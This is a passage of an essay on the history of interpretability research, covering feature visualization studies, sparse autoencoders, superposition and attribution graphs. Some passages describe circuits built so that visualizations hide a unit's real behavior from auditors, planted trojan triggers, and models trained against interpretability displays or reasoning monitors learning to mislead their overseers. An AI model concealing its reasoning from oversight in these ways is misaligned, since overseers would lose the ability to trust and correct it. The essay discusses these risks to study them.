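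More recent systems often describe an image by its strongest features from a sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) searches medical scans this way and finds little improvement beyond about ten features per image. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) treats such features as "visual words" and ranks images with a formula from text search. This resembles the idea of an alphabet for images, although the user doesn't necessarily see the features.

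Ordinary words have also proved more useful than Carter and colleagues expected. CLIP can match a written description to images that nobody has labeled. Even in the 2026 system for medical scans, a doctor can type a request, and a language model translates it into features. The translation fails when no suitable feature exists. One of the two models tested had no clean feature for the abdomen, and a search for abdominal scans returned images of the chest.

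### Summarizing a collection

Summaries of datasets have developed in a similar way. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares two collections of images by measuring how strongly each feature responds to each collection. It ranks the features by the size of the difference and describes the top ones in words. In one test, both collections are mainly photographs of dogs, but about 5 percent of the images in one also contain surfboards and about 5 percent of those in the other contain motorcycles. The program has to name these two objects.

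Flora and colleagues scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the correct words, with 1 for a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.55. An older method, which captions the images and asks a language model to compare the captions, averaged 0.30 and took far more resources to run. Their method can reveal a difference only if the autoencoder has learned a feature for it, so they added a second procedure that finds the most distinctive images in each collection and captions only those.

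*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does similar work on text, using more than 61,000 labeled features from a language model to compare, group and search documents.

People now use a network's internal representations to summarize collections, as Carter and colleagues hoped, but the summary is usually a ranked list, not an atlas. Lists make it easier to compare collections, because a feature for surfboards remains the same feature in every collection, whereas each collection's atlas would have a new layout and the user would have to find the surfboards in each one. An atlas is better suited to browsing when the user doesn't know what to look for, and a rare group of images may be easier to notice as a small island than as item 40 on a list. No one seems to have compared the two with real users.

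### Later maps

Other researchers adapted the atlas. *DORA* (2022) maps a network's units instead of its activations, to find units that behave unlike all the others. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) makes an atlas for one feature at a time, showing the different ways images excite or suppress it.

Carter made atlases of CLIP in 2021. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes one of them, a map of emotions, more fully than the others. For each word in a long list of emotions, the researchers worked out which image neurons helped CLIP match a picture to a phrase such as "I feel jealous." Jealousy came out as roughly success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. They mapped all the words and colored them by non-negative matrix factorization, the method that had divided the puppy and kitten into groups. With two factors,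 the colors roughly followed the two scales that psychologists use most, how pleasant a feeling is and how intense it is. With seven, they closely matched a standard list of basic emotions, except that a group related to affection replaced disgust.

The map resembles the "feeling wheels" that psychologists draw by hand, which is striking for a network trained on pictures and captions. But the resemblance isn't independent support for the psychology, because the emotion words came from a list that the wheels are also based on, and the people who wrote the captions already used those words in the usual ways.

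Since then, most new maps have shown sparse autoencoder features in language models. A model can have hundreds of thousands of these features, far too many to read one by one. PAIR, a Google group that works on how people use AI, published a map of 16,384 features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, made one for the language model Llama 3.3 70B, where users can find a feature and use it to steer the model's output. Each dot on these maps has a written label instead of a generated picture. The maps come close to the "human-interpretable" language for text that Carter and colleagues hoped for in 2019.

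The old layout problems remain. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found two features for music albums that were each other's nearest neighbors in the model but that UMAP had placed apart. Their tool adds a diagram of linked clusters beside the map, as TopoAct did. It also lets users start with concepts they care about, such as foods and animals, instead of seeing every feature at once.

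Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, reduce the clutter with several levels of detail. Users start with a few representative features and open up the area around any of them. Exploring 36,864 features of a small language model this way led to a rare one for dashes and list markers inside a large group about punctuation. The map arranges features by the meaning of short descriptions that a language model wrote. Features with similar descriptions therefore appear close together, but the small model doesn't necessarily use them in similar ways.

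In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) published similar atlases online for biology, covering more than 107,000 features from two models trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. In the larger model, the features point in directions nearly at right angles to one another, so the angles between them are little help in deciding which ones belong together. Kendiukhov instead grouped features that tend to be active together, and found 141 groups across the model's 18 layers, for processes such as cell division and immune signaling. Linking one layer to the next remained difficult because only 2 to 3 percent of the features in any layer had a match in the adjacent layer.

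## Do the pictures tell people what a network is doing?

Most of these displays, from the semantic dictionary to the activation atlas, work only if people draw the right conclusion from a synthetic picture. Carter and colleagues checked a few of their own conclusions by pasting baseballs and other patches onto photographs, but they didn't test whether other people could read the pictures. Researchers at the University of Tübingen began testing this in 2020, and they and others have since run experiments with more than two thousand people.

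### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1, the convolutional neural network (CNN) in the Distill articles. In each trial, a participant had to pick which of two photographs would strongly activate a channel. Some trials gave no reference images. In the others, the participant also saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very little. These were either feature visualizations made by the 2017 Distill method or other photographs from ImageNet. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

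The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent of the time with photographs. Without reference images they did little better than chance. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had meant the photographs to be a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

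A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, participants scored 64 percent if it was synthetic and 73 percent if it was a photograph. With the full set of 18, they scored 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published pictures are unusually clear because their authors select them. Channels singled out in Distill as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

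Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic pictures were, and a few found them exhausting. Doing the experiment reliably made the pictures seem more intuitive for only one of three channels. The researchers admitted they were often surprised when participants chose correctly.

Borowski and colleagues defended testing people on photographs on the grounds that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural images, though this could give photographs an unfair advantage as clues. A more serious problem is that participants can get the right answer by noticing a mere correlation, such as the grass in photographs of dogs. Feature visualization was supposed to separate such correlations from what causes the network's response.

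### Covering part of the photograph

The same group therefore designed a task in which noticing the grass wouldn't help. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responded to dogs should choose the copy in which the dog was still visible.

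Fifty online workers did the task under each of five conditions. They were right 67 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 60 percent with no reference images. Workers shown photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch were right 66 or 67 percent of the time. Two of the paper's authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored about 63 percent.

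So the synthetic pictures gave some help, but showed no advantage over other kinds of reference image in separating causes from correlations. However, the test is crude. A large square can cover a dog's ear and snout together, and every kind of reference image helped so little that one could not have beaten another by much.

A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, proposes measuring an explanation's usefulness as the rate of correct predictions with it minus the rate without it. By that measure, feature visualizations scored about 30 percentage points in the first task and 7 in the second.

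### Bigger networks and harder questions

Both studies used a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, perhaps because they have enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task again to compare nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million adjustable settings, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

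None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on all of them, and slightly lower on the newest designs. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. They did not test visualizations for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted method for making them. Visualizations of a network trained to resist adversarial examples were noticeably more useful than those of the ordinary version, but still less useful than photographs.

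The most damaging result came from making the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Until then, the photographs to choose between had come from the extreme ends of a channel's range. Zimmermann and colleagues drew the strongly activating one from the 99th percentile instead, so it still activated the channel more than nearly all other photographs. Scores fell almost to chance with feature visualizations, and sharply but not as far with reference photographs. Both kinds of reference image show a channel's most extreme behavior, and people apparently learned little from them about how it behaves the rest of the time.

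Even the scores on the easy task were probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the photograph version of the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking. These revealed almost nothing about what the unit responded to, yet people were right 60 percent of the time for one network and 54 percent for the other. They could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Subtracting these baselines also reversed the order of the two networks. This flaw doesn't explain why photographs beat feature visualizations, since Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they left out the weakly activating images.

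### How to make a feather detector look like a donut

People in these experiments had trouble reading pictures that were presumably accurate. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a picture can also be completely wrong about the unit it depicts. The paper's "fooling circuit" makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while the unit's feature visualization shows a donut.

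The circuit uses two units that the network already has, F for feathers and D for donuts. The researchers add a small classifier, E, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that a feature visualization program is working on. This is an easy distinction, because the program starts from noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. The classifier was right 99.5 percent of the time. Three more units then combine the results. In simplified form, with *k* standing for some very large number, they compute:

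B = max(0, D − *k*E)

C = max(0, F − *k*(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose *k* is 1,000 and the network receives a photograph of a feather, for which F is 8, D is 1 and E is 1. Then B is 0, because 1 − 1,000 is negative, and C is 8. The new unit A therefore has an activation of 8, the same as the feather unit. When someone runs feature visualization on A, E becomes 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The program can then increase A only by drawing a donut.

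Geirhos and colleagues built such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and shuffled all the pictures. With a small change, they could make the units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that feature visualization usually drives a unit to a much higher activation than any photograph does. The researchers added units with thresholds so high that no photograph in the training set could activate them. Feature visualization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of another network, and the network's accuracy did not change.

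A company might use these tricks to hide something from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues thought this would seldom be plausible. They mainly wanted to prove that a unit's picture may not match its ordinary behavior. They then looked for signs of the same mismatch in a network that nobody had altered.

If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Researchers measured this similarity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored near 0, which means the neurons activated by a cat visualization were about as similar to those activated by cat photographs as the neurons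 activated by a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their measurements support this for visualizations of whole classes, the only kind they checked. Most of Distill's displays show neurons in hidden layers, which a picture reaches after passing through fewer layers.

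### What a maximum can and can't reveal

The paper also examines when people could rely on a feature visualization. Blair Bilodeau, who had earlier proved the limits of attribution methods, worked out most of the mathematics. At its best, feature visualization finds the image that activates a unit most and, when run in reverse, the image that activates it least. Suppose those activations are 1 and 0, and someone who has seen both images must predict the activation for a new photograph. A person who always guesses 0.5 will never be wrong by more than 0.5.

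The paper proves that no way of reading the two images can guarantee more accurate predictions. For any unit, another possible unit has exactly the same two images, but the reader's prediction for it is off by at least half the range on some input. The reader can't even be sure whether a new photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true even if the reader knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

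A guarantee requires knowing a lot about the unit in advance. If its activation depends linearly on a single variable, for example, the two extremes determine every value in between. If the activation can change only very gradually between similar images, the reader can at least tell which extreme it is closer to.

The theorem describes a worst case that real units don't reach, since Borowski's participants could not have scored 82 percent if the pictures had been uninformative. But it applies to every method that only looks for a maximum, however good its pictures look, and the drop almost to chance at the 99th percentile shows that the problem also occurs in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combining them with other evidence.

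### Appealing pictures and untested stories

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued more broadly that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and too seldom made claims that an experiment could prove wrong. They thought pictures made this worse because "an evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is accurate.

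They pointed to saliency maps as a warning. Other researchers had found that several kinds of these maps looked almost the same after they replaced all the network's settings with random ones. The maps followed the edges of objects, which people find important anyway, so they looked convincing even when they had little to do with the network.

Feature visualizations can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos borrowed Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. The "optimal" image for this neuron may be a plain gray square, which looks nothing like static. The square is the single most likely image, but hardly any real examples are near it, as with the center of White's latent space.

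An accurate picture of a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron matters. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks in a way that discouraged individual neurons from specializing in particular classes. These networks generally worked as well as networks trained without this constraint, and sometimes better.

They showed how to turn a vague claim into one that could be proved wrong. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too loose to test. A stronger version is that removing neurons selective for curves will make the network worse at recognizing round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will do more damage. The stronger version also includes results that would count against it, such as greater damage from removing a pattern spread across many neurons.

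### How good are the replies?

The most direct defense is that someone can use a picture to form a hypothesis and then test it by other means. Leavitt and Morcos themselves accepted this. The baseball on the whale is a good example, because the atlas suggested a prediction that the network could have refuted. "Zoom In" later discussed what evidence such claims need. But most of the pictures in the Distill articles were not tested this way, and the objection applies fully to those. By 2026, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, methods that intervene in a network were more often producing claims that could be proved wrong, though they still lacked stable units to intervene on and predictable effects.

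*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also offers some evidence on how well pictures suggest hypotheses. It planted 12 hidden bugs, called trojans, in an image network. Each made the network misbehave when a certain trigger appeared in an image, and the task was to discover the trigger. Seven existing methods that synthesize images did better than 16 saliency methods, even though the saliency methods worked from images that already contained the trigger. The synthesis methods still had "much room for improvement." Synthetic pictures have an advantage in this task because an ordinary collection of photographs may contain no example of a trigger.

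The argument that photographs show only correlation is right in principle, and the dog-fur neuron that responded to a spoon shows that synthetic pictures can correct a wrong first impression. But in the experiment with covered photographs, synthetic pictures gave people no such benefit on average. Scores varied greatly from channel to channel, but for most channels the kind of reference image made little difference, so the synthetic pictures don't seem to have been excellent for many channels and useless for the rest.

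Finally, one could argue that novices' predictions are the wrong test. Carter and Nielsen expected powerful representations to look strange at first, and no one in these studies practiced for weeks, unlike the children who learned the abacus. The experts' results weaken this argument but don't refute it, because some experts may have known such networks well but worked little with the pictures.

Neuroscientists use the pictures for another purpose, as stimuli they can test in experiments without having to guess correctly what the pictures mean. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the method to a model of the human visual system, as Bladon and Bent did, and cites an earlier experiment in which such images drove the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex.

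### Better pictures

The Tübingen experiments tested the 2017 method, which its authors had tuned to GoogLeNet. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MaCo, the refinement that fixes the strength of each wave. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people the task with covered photographs, using the output units of three other networks. People did better with MaCo's pictures than with the older ones, which did not help significantly more than having no pictures. The experiment didn't test photographs as reference images. Fel and colleagues also warned that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation.

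Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further and stopped maximizing activations. Their program takes photographs that strongly activate a neuron, records the activations they produce in earlier layers, and looks for an image whose activations have the same distribution. If a channel's activations across four positions in real photographs are typically 0, 0, 1 and 5, the new image should produce the same four values, in any arrangement. If that channel detects eyes, an image full of repeated eyes would produce too many 5s. The program also gives less weight to activations that don't contribute to the neuron's activation, such as those for the grass behind a bird.

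VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize. For one standard network, CLIP correctly classified 67 percent of them, compared with 13 percent of MaCo's, 7 percent of those made by the Distill method and 69 percent of real photographs. In a study, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures as better matches for class names and for photographs that activated a neuron, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the right class.

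But recognizing a zebra in a picture is easier than predicting what a network will do. VITAL also makes its pictures realistic by imitating the photographs that activate a neuron, so it may bring back some of the correlations that synthetic pictures were meant to remove. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* lists VITAL among the methods whose hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes an alternative called EnergyDPS.

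Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They showed participants a MaCo picture of a feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The researchers analyzed responses from 377 people to features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers.

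On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people scored 86 at locating the features of a network trained in the older way, on labeled images. They scored between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size. Features were easier to understand in networks where they were active in small, well-defined areas, though six networks is a small sample for this comparison.

People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, one of the newer networks, but those features were the hardest to locate. Leavitt and Morcos had warned about this false sense of understanding.

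Everyone in this study saw photographs and heatmaps along with the synthetic picture, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the synthetic picture helped. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations did no better than people who saw only photographs. VITAL's pictures might produce a different result, but its published comparisons are with other synthetic pictures.

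## Why did the work move from interfaces to circuits, and what has been built since?

Some of the people who made the pictures changed their aim before anyone had tested the pictures on volunteers. In "Zoom In," published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study. A weight sets how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers that of another neuron it connects to. They were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing the connections inside InceptionV1.

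Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, modeled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, such as curves or floppy ears, each of which corresponds to a neuron or a particular mixture of neurons. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, small groups that carry out a computation a person can follow. The third, called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Schwann was badly wrong about how cells form, but Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out false.

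Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in four well-known image networks. They wrote that if universality proved mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year.

### How a network detects a curve

The layer mixed3b has a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron for a different orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors earlier in the network. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detect the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Early detectors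 for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

As an invented example, suppose the path has three positions, with weights of 1 for early detectors of the right orientation and −1 for detectors of the opposite orientation. A matching curve activates the right detectors at 2 in each position, for a total of 6. A curve bending the other way gives −6, which the network sets to zero. A straight line might weakly activate both kinds, at 0.5 each, so their contributions cancel.

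Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualizations of the neurons showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons responded to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbor's rose. The weights implemented a method for detecting curves, and neurons in later layers used the results to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

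The handmade circuit is the most convincing of these, because it is hard to build a working copy of something one has misunderstood. It could still miss something, since the original had many small weights that nobody could explain. Feature visualizations, which users of the semantic dictionary had relied on as labels, became one piece of evidence among several in "Zoom In".

### Interpretability as a natural science

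Researchers had no agreed way to judge interpretability work. Those from machine learning tended to want a benchmark that scored each method, and those who studied how people use computers tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could refute. Circuits suited this approach because they were small, and someone who understood one should be able to predict what would happen when its weights changed.

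They acknowledged that claims about circuits cover far less than a network's overall behavior. They thought researchers could, with enough effort, break statements about that behavior into statements about circuits, but had not done this for any complete network.

The new standard changed what counted as success. Carter and Nielsen had wanted to know whether a tool helped people think in new ways, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" had called for displays that would not mislead their users. A claim about a circuit can be true even if nobody finds the circuit useful and only its discoverers can follow it. This standard made the work easier to check, which Leavitt and Morcos called for later that year, but it also let researchers do excellent work on circuits without learning whether a display of them would help anyone else. Carter also co-wrote "Zoom In", so the same people held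 both aims at different times, or perhaps at once.

Some of the older hope that people could learn new ideas from models remained. Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not expected such a feature, and suggested it was a small example of a useful abstraction that people could learn from a model. They also defended pictures as scientific evidence. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years, they wrote, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one.

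### The journal stops

"Zoom In" opened a series of short articles on circuits, but the journal that published them did not last much longer. On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become permanent. Several of its volunteers had burned out. Editors had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They also had to coach authors and then decide whether to reject their articles. Because few people did this kind of work, many articles came from the editors themselves, which some critics took for self-promotion.

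The editors no longer thought that a journal did much to win academic credit for interactive articles, because open-minded institutions valued good work wherever it appeared and conservative ones had not changed their position. They thought the obstacles for authors were the effort such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required. They expected most authors to publish on their own websites rather than in a journal.

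There is no sign that Distill has reopened, but others now use its format. ICLR Blogposts (2026), a machine learning conference's track for web articles, published pieces on topics from efficient computation to how networks represent artistic style. Companies also publish their own work. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

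The editors were therefore largely right about self-publication, at least for interpretability. But a company's website is less likely to offer the outside review and independence from any one institution that they valued in Distill. New venues also do little about the shortage of time and skill that the editors considered the real problem.

### One neuron, several meanings

Research on circuits had a difficulty of its own, which Olah and colleagues described at the start. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In their 2020 article, Olah and colleagues argued that it was not detecting something cats and cars have in common, because its feature visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

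Polysemantic neurons undermine the semantic dictionary, which pairs each neuron with a picture. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars but its picture shows a cat, the display is wrong for a photograph of a car, even though the neuron is active. The problem is worse for circuits, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

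"Zoom In" also proposed an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature appeared to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has neurons, as long as the features that share neurons seldom occur together.

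A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. In its simplest form, training makes this quantity small:

‖*a* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *a* is the list of activations, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

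In a layer with two neurons, cats might activate the first, dogs the second, and cars both equally. Suppose the autoencoder has learned a direction of length 1 for each, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1) and car at about (0.71, 0.71). It could then reconstruct activations of (4, 4) from 4 of cat and 4 of dog, for a total strength of 8, or from about 5.7 of car alone. The penalty is lower for car alone, so the autoencoder would represent the activations as a car, whereas a dictionary of single neurons would have labeled them as a cat and a dog.

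The method can also fail in this example. A photograph of a cat beside a dog produces the same (4, 4), and the autoencoder wrongly identifies a car. Exact matches like this are less likely in real layers because they have thousands of neurons, but the autoencoder still relies on the assumption that the explanation with the lowest total is the true one.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders in areas ranging from medical scans to language models, and confidence in them has risen and fallen. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that by 2024 and 2025, teams mapping the same model were getting different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that the autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and using those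 concepts to steer the models.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, the second author of "Zoom In" (2020), who had moved to Goodfire, said that InceptionV1 does not contain the superposition he had helped report. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he wrote that he and Olah had misread the car circuit. They had thought the network was storing the car among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, an explanation the 2020 article had ruled out.

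Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's design, made worse by weak tools, for making its late layers hard to interpret. After changing the design but not the size or the training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, where he had previously found almost none. He thinks most neurons that respond to odd mixtures came to do so gradually. One neuron first detected "iy," then "diy," and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy."

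Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one meaning. They are also hard to reconcile with experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that none of the other networks they tested, including several newer designs, was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The volunteers in those experiments had to predict a neuron's response from a few images, while Cammarata could study a neuron for as long as he liked.

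In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published stronger evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied the neurons of a language model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92 percent of the neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on strong activations. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

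Random text makes this a fairly easy test, since almost any description of a neuron that responds to Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from other passages. The volunteers in the photograph experiments also did well when they had to choose between extremes. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions worked best for the strongest activations, and they accept that some neurons have several meanings.

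Others are less optimistic than Cammarata. In the same account, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models.

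Both sides could be partly right. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. She reasons that if superposition were everywhere, the interference would drown out the signal. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January 2026, had already reported that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. If results like these hold up, a dictionary of single neurons would be a more reasonable tool than it looked in 2020.

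### From Dallas to Austin

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" let readers click on a floppy ear and trace it back to the simpler shapes behind it. The closest equivalent for language models is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah and Carter, introduced at Anthropic in March 2025.

To trace how a model reaches an answer, researchers first replace its neurons with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and approximates a layer's calculation using features that are easier to interpret. They then draw a graph in which each active feature is a node and the lines show how much each feature contributed to the next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas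 to Austin.

This design avoids some of the earlier displays' problems with attribution. To draw a graph, the program freezes the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, so that the direct contributions to each feature add up, as in the linear function 4*x* + 5*y*. But the graph doesn't explain why attention went where it did, and it describes the transcoder's imitation of the model instead of the model itself. Researchers therefore have to check it by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes. Some features also have no clear meaning, so the method works for only some prompts.

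The displays spread quickly. Anthropic released its code in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described the replications and extensions that five organizations had worked on together by August. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could change features in the viewer as well as look at them. Neuronpedia later added graphs by a team at Fudan University that include attention, drawn as triangles among the circles. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers academic researchers a simpler interface in which they can group features, connect the groups and test the effect of altering one.

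### What changed between two models?

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also proposed comparing models. Activation atlases were little use for this because each had its own layout. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* calls the goal "model diffing," after the tool that shows programmers which lines of code have changed. Model diffing would be most useful when a model starts behaving strangely after further training.

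Unlike lines of code, however, features don't have fixed identities. If two teams can find different features in the same model, then a difference between the features found in two models may come from how they were found. Neurons avoid this problem when the models are successive versions of one network, since neuron 538 is still neuron 538 after more training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists this as an advantage of neurons, because applying learned features throughout training takes additional computation.

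Cammarata has made comparisons of this kind by following neurons as they grew during training and by training versions of his improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Two networks that different laboratories trained from scratch are harder to compare because their neurons don't correspond one to one. If universality turned out to be true, researchers could at least look for the same features in both.

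### Right answers for the right reasons

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability," from a Google Research team, proposed letting people correct a model's reasoning as well as its answers, because a model can discriminate in subtle ways that aren't clear from any one answer. A person who could see which features led to a decision might object to one of them. Since the displays are computed with differentiable operations, that objection could be used directly to train the model.

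The same passage warns that training would then be "optimizing our model to look the way we want in our interface," and that the model might end up fooling people. Suppose a network decides on loans, and a display lists every feature that contributes more than 1 to the decision. A feature for the applicant's neighborhood contributes 2, and someone marks it as unacceptable. Training could remove that influence, or it could spread it over four features that contribute 0.5 each. The display would then list none of them, and the network would still reject the same people. Geirhos and colleagues later built a network by hand whose pictures misrepresented its behavior. Training could produce something similar in the loan example without anyone intending it.

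Most of the newer tools avoid the danger by not going as far as the proposal. Neuronpedia users can suppress a feature and watch the answer change, but the model doesn't learn from this. Neuronpedia also hosts an OpenAI project on models trained to have few connections, which makes their circuits easier to follow. This training rewards simplicity in general but doesn't reward the model for having any particular reason.

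People can also read a language model's reasoning more easily now, in the text it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes using this text to monitor a model's behavior. The 2018 warning also applies to this text. A written explanation is useful evidence about a model as long as nobody has trained the model to write explanations that look good.

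### Who reads the graphs?

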